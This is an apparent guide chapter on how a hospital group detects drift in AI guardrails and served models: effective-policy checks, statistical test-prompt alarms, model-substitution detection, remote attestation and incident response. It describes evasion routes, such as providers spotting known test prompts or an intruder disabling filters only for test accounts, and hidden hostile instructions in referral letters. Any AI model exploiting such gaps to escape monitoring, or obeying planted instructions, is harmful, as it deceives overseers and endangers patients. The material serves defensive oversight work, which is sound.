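When Priya Nair's emergency override ends after four hours, the gateway should return the wards to version 14. Larkmoor can check this by reading the settings in force, sending test prompts, or getting signed evidence from the hardware about what each server loaded. These checks are meant to find drift, an unapproved difference between the baseline and what is running. Each check can miss drift that another would find, so passing one isn't enough.

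### Reading the settings in force

A settings check has to cover the values the running service is using as well as those in its files. If an engineer corrects the threshold file but forgets to restart the gateway, the file will match version 14 while the gateway still applies the old threshold. Larkmoor's gateway should have a read-only command that reports the values in use, and software on another machine should compare them with the baseline every hour.

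On Bedrock, the call described in AWS's *DescribeEffectivePolicy* returns the merged policy that applies to an account. AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* recommends checking this result after each policy change. Larkmoor should also check it on a schedule, because the person who causes drift may not know or admit that anything has changed. Suppose the letter-drafting tool runs on Bedrock in London and Frankfurt, and one morning the comparison looks like this:

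| Item | Baseline | Effective policy |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail version, London | 7 | 7 |
| Guardrail version, Frankfurt | 7 | 6 |
| Models excluded | Two embedding models | Two embedding models |
| Checking of system instructions | Comprehensive | Comprehensive |

Someone may have forgotten to update Frankfurt when releasing version 7, or may have changed it back since. The result can include the time of the policy's last update, according to AWS's *EffectivePolicy*. If someone has edited the policy twice, only the later time appears.

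The call also doesn't return access rules, such as one that stops staff from removing a guardrail. It also omits guardrails that an account's own administrator enforces. Those appear in a separate call, `ListEnforcedGuardrailsConfiguration`, which Larkmoor should make in every region it uses.

A policy can also be in place without working properly. AWS's *list_accounts_with_invalid_effective_policy* explains that a merged policy that fails validation isn't fully enforced on all the intended accounts. Larkmoor can list the affected accounts from its management account. AWS also sends an alert, which *About invalid effective policy alerts* describes as a banner on a console page and an entry in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log. Staff might not open that page for a week, so the log entry should trigger an alert to the on-call engineer.

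Scheduled checks can't show what happened between runs, but the model's replies can help. AWS's *GuardrailAssessment* shows that replies from Converse, one of Bedrock's methods for calling a model, can include details of the guardrail that ran. AWS's *AppliedGuardrailDetails* lists these details, including the guardrail's identifier, its version (a number or "DRAFT"), and whether the request, the account or the organisation applied it. If Larkmoor's gateway logs these details, the security team can search for every reply that didn't go through version 7 of the organisation's guardrail.

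AWS marks all these fields as optional, so a reply without them may still have passed through the guardrail. Larkmoor should find out how often they are missing when everything is working, and investigate any increase.

All of this is AWS's own record of its settings. None of the fields identifies the classifier that scored the text, so the hospital couldn't tell from them if AWS replaced the classifier with a weaker one. A bug could also make Larkmoor's own gateway ignore the threshold while still reporting the right value. Test prompts can reveal both problems.

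### Test prompts

Suppose the security team draws 50 harmful prompts at random from a large collection and sends them through the ward assistant. The approved filter blocks 95% of such prompts, and a weakened setting would block 80%. On average the filter would miss 2.5 prompts under the approved setting and 10 under the weakened one, so the team sets an alarm for seven or more misses.

If the prompts are independent and the filter misses each with probability *p*, the chance of exactly *k* misses is

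C(50, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(50 − *k*),

where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* prompts out of 50. Adding this up from seven to 50 gives about 1.2% when *p* is 5% and about 90% when *p* is 20%. The alarm therefore sounds falsely in about one run in 85 and detects the weakened setting in nine runs out of ten.

But with hourly runs, a 1.2% false alarm rate means about two false alarms a week. Requiring two bad runs in a row almost eliminates false alarms but delays detection.

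| Rule, with hourly runs | False alarms a year | Weakened setting detected within two runs | Within four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run with seven or more misses | About 103 | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| Two such runs in a row | About 1.2 | 80% | 97% |

The team can avoid most of the delay by sending 50 new prompts as soon as a run fails, instead of waiting an hour. If the alarm sounds only when both sets fail, there is still about one false alarm a year, and the chance of detecting the weakened setting within two hourly runs rises from 80% to 96%.

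Small changes are much harder to detect this way. In Larkmoor's tests, version 15 caught 88% of harmful requests. If the gateway failed to switch the wards back from version 15, a set of 50 prompts would reach seven misses only about 39% of the time, and two sets in a row about 16% of the time. The drift would last more than six hours on average before the alarm sounded, whereas an hourly check of the settings would find it within an hour.

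The calculation also requires new prompts for each run. If the team sends the same 50 every hour, a filter that always scores the same text the same way will miss the same ones each time. If the weakened setting missed only five of them, the alarm would never sound, however many times the team ran the test. If the approved setting missed seven, the alarm would sound every hour, and a second run could not show whether it was false.

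Repeating one prompt is an inefficient way to detect changes to a model, even when its answers vary. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that sending five prompts ten times each revealed changes better than sending one prompt 50 times.

Fixed prompts are still useful if the team compares each one with its own history. If the filter has blocked a prompt every hour for a month and then lets it through, something has probably changed, even if the total number of misses is normal. Larkmoor could use a small fixed set for this comparison and random prompts to estimate the block rate.

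Fixed prompts are also easy to recognise. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest provider could detect known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. An intruder on Larkmoor's gateway could similarly leave the filter on only for the account that runs the tests. The team should therefore send some test prompts through the same accounts and network routes that the wards use, and reword them regularly.

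### Detecting a different model behind an API

Harmful test prompts mainly test the filters. If a provider replaced or altered the model, deliberately or through a fault like those that affected Claude in 2025, the filters could still block about as many prompts as before.

Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap way to detect such a change without seeing the weights. At temperature zero, a model usually gives the same first token every time it receives the same prompt. For a few prompts, however, two tokens are nearly tied, and tiny numerical differences between runs determine which one appears. Even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, so the first token stops varying.

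To find these prompts, a customer sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those whose answers vary. The customer records 50 answers to each of five such prompts, later sends each prompt three more times, and compares the new answers with the recorded ones.

The researchers tested this on nine open models that they had changed to varying degrees. They used AUC to measure how well the method distinguished changed models from unchanged ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.9 and cost about $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The next best method that used only the model's replies scored 0.61 at the same cost.

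A 23-day trial on 53 commercial services found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

This method would suit Larkmoor as an early warning, but it can't show whether a change is harmful or whether the provider was serving the right model at the start. It also depends on suitable prompts, which the researchers found for about three quarters of the 131 services they searched. The prompts are short and mostly meaningless, so they would probably not reveal a lower filter threshold. If the method detects a change, Larkmoor should rerun its safety tests.

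It is harder to tell which model a provider is using. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish four models' replies from those of their compressed copies, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of replies also failed to detect a compressed copy that supplied a fifth of them.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) was better at detecting a model other than the one claimed. It needs the claimed model's weights, so it works only for open models. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and calculates how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it. Honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, which tend to make the whole batch more or less surprising, so the method fits one temperature to the batch and then counts the replies that are still very surprising. Too many such replies suggest that another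 model wrote some of the batch.

The researchers, who work at TokenRhythm Technologies, tested 26 services they had classed as honest. The method wrongly flagged each one in at most 6.9% of audits. When another model supplied a tenth of the replies, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and test conditions. But on the Qwen developer's own platform, it almost never detected one older Qwen model replacing its successor in longer replies. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took at most about eight minutes on one GPU, the type of chip that runs most models.

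A provider could pass this audit with a copy that Larkmoor would reject, because the method treats some compressed copies as legitimate and compression can weaken a model's refusals. Services that advertised 4-bit copies of Qwen passed nearly every audit.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can detect compression because it removes most of the randomness. Software that samples tokens uses random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A customer who knows the seed and has the weights can recalculate which token the model should have chosen at each step. More than 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. The method detected 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Small differences in temperature were harder to detect in one model when the provider and the customer used different chips.

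At temperature zero the customer doesn't need the seed, so Larkmoor could already use this method to spot-check a provider of open models. It couldn't do the same for Claude, because Anthropic doesn't publish the weights.

In principle, a provider could use a mathematical method called a zero-knowledge proof to prove each calculation without revealing its weights. But Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about half an hour per token for a model of 13 billion weights. At that speed, proving a reply of 2,000 tokens would take about 41 days.

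### Remote attestation

Some processors offer a faster alternative. They can run software in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of memory that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read or change. Remote attestation is a way for the processor to show another computer which software it loaded there. On one of Larkmoor's model servers it could work as follows:

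1. As the server starts, the processor hashes the software and settings it loads. It stores the result, called a measurement, where that software can't rewrite it.
2. A checking program on another machine sends the server a new random number. The processor puts this number and the measurement in a report and signs it with a key protected by the hardware. The random number stops an intruder from reusing yesterday's report.
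3. The checking program verifies the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the approved value for version 14.
4. If everything matches, the program releases the key that decrypts the model's weights, in a form that only the measured software can open. A server with the wrong software never gets the key and can't run the model.

The last step turns the check into enforcement. It also strengthens the signature check that Larkmoor makes before loading a model, because an intruder who controlled the server could disable the signature check but could not forge the processor's report.

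Attestation covers only what the processor measured. If the gateway reads its thresholds from a database after it starts, someone could change them there without changing the measurement. To prevent this, Larkmoor would have to include version 14's signed manifest in the measured software and make that software refuse any file that doesn't match it. Attestation also doesn't reveal changes that an attacker makes later by exploiting a flaw in the approved software. The isolated memory keeps out the rest of the machine, but the approved software can still alter its own settings. Daily restarts and test prompts therefore remain useful.

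The slowdown seems acceptable. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model on an NVIDIA H100 chip with and without this protection. With it, the first token took 9% longer with one request at a time and 16% longer with 64 at once. Total output fell by 15% with one request and by 3% with 64. These figures come from one small model on one chip, so Larkmoor should measure the slowdown on its own hosts. It might also have to buy newer machines, because NVIDIA first offered this protection on GPUs of the H100's generation.

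### Proof that a guardrail ran

Attestation can also cover individual replies. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system for developers who want to keep their agents' instructions secret. A public program containing the guardrail starts inside a trusted execution environment, where the hardware measures it. The program then loads the developer's private agent and passes all the agent's inputs and outputs through the guardrail. For each reply, the hardware signs a document containing the measurement and a hash of the prompt and reply. A user can compare the measurement with the published guardrail code and check that the hash matches the conversation.

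The researchers altered the guardrail code in 10 trials, the signed document in 100 and the reply in another 100, and verification correctly failed every time. Latency was on average 34% higher than on an ordinary server. Creating each proof took about 100 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds.

The server cost 18.5 times as much as the machine it was compared with, but that machine was very small and cost about one cent an hour. Running the server continuously costs about $1,600 a year more, which a hospital group could afford.

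A valid proof doesn't mean that the reply is safe. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails in the experiment, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in the test data, so the rest could have come with a valid proof. A dishonest developer could also study the public guardrail and write an agent that gets past it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say that nobody should advertise their system as proof of safety.

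Their test setup had another gap. The measured program called Llama Guard through an outside API, so the proof covered the program but not Llama Guard itself. Larkmoor could close this gap by also running the filter's weights inside the protected environment, although this would need a larger and more expensive machine.

### What an outside customer can verify

Suppose Larkmoor uses somebody else's service and can't inspect the servers. The table shows what each kind of evidence could establish.

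| Evidence | What Larkmoor can verify | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Settings reported by the platform | The reported settings match the baseline | The report is accurate and the filter works |
| Random test prompts | The filter blocks about as many as before | The provider doesn't treat tests differently |
| Prompts with nearly tied answers | The model has probably changed or stayed the same since the first test | The original model was the right one |
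| Comparison with open weights | The replies are consistent with the claimed model | Any differences the test allows are harmless |
| Attestation | The server loaded software with the approved measurement | The hardware, whoever controls its signing keys, and the review of that software |

Attestation is the strongest evidence in the table, but it requires the provider's cooperation and shifts users' trust to another company. In Jin and colleagues' system, users have to trust AWS to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys, so a customer who doubts AWS gains little from the proof.

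With a closed model, Larkmoor could confirm that a server's measurement matches the value the provider published. A match would show only that the provider was running the version it had named, and Larkmoor would have to test the model to find out how the weights behave. An independent auditor with access to the weights and the serving software could confirm that the measurement belongs to the version the auditor tested.

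### Responding to drift

Suppose the hourly settings check at 10:00 finds the Frankfurt guardrail on version 6. Unlike version 7, version 6 doesn't scan referral letters for hidden hostile instructions. The security team saves a copy of the policy and the logs, then pauses the letter-drafting tool in Frankfurt at 10:05. Staff can write their own letters for an hour, so the pause does little harm. For the ward assistant, the team would instead send requests to a server that still matched the baseline.

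If no grant or change record explains the difference, the team should suspend the account that made the edit before restoring anything. Otherwise the same person could repeat the edit.

To restore the service, the team releases the whole approved policy again, since the person who changed the version number may have changed other settings too. The team then repeats the settings check and sends a test letter containing a hidden instruction. The tool goes back into service only if the guardrail blocks that letter and the details in the reply show version 7.

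Next, the team needs to find the calls that version 6 handled. The settings matched at 09:00, but the reply details in the gateway's log show that version 6 took over at 09:20 and handled 310 calls before the pause. The team should also search earlier logs, in case someone switched to version 6 and back between two checks. It adds any calls with missing guardrail details to the list. If Larkmoor hadn't logged those details, it would have to review every call since the last successful check and could still miss an earlier switch.

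The team runs the stored text of all 310 calls through version 7, much as Anthropic used a newer model to search its unfiltered contractor conversations. The team should check the original replies instead of generating new ones, because the model might answer the same prompt differently today. Someone reads the six calls that version 7 flags and a random sample of the rest, since version 7 misses some attacks. If a hidden instruction changed a letter, the hospital corrects the letter and contacts whoever received it. The team also checks every tool call in the affected conversations and reverses any unauthorised action it can. The gateway should suspend the usual 30-day deletion for these calls until the review is finished.

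Drift can also make a filter too strict. In that case, the team should look through the blocked requests for urgent questions and make sure the staff who asked them got an answer some other way.

If the provider caused the drift by changing its model or filters, Larkmoor may be unable to restore the old version. It can ask the provider what changed, move to another version it has already tested, or suspend the riskiest uses while it tests the new one. If the new version passes, the team should approve it as a new baseline and choose new reference prompts, because checks using the old ones would keep detecting a change that Larkmoor has already accepted.
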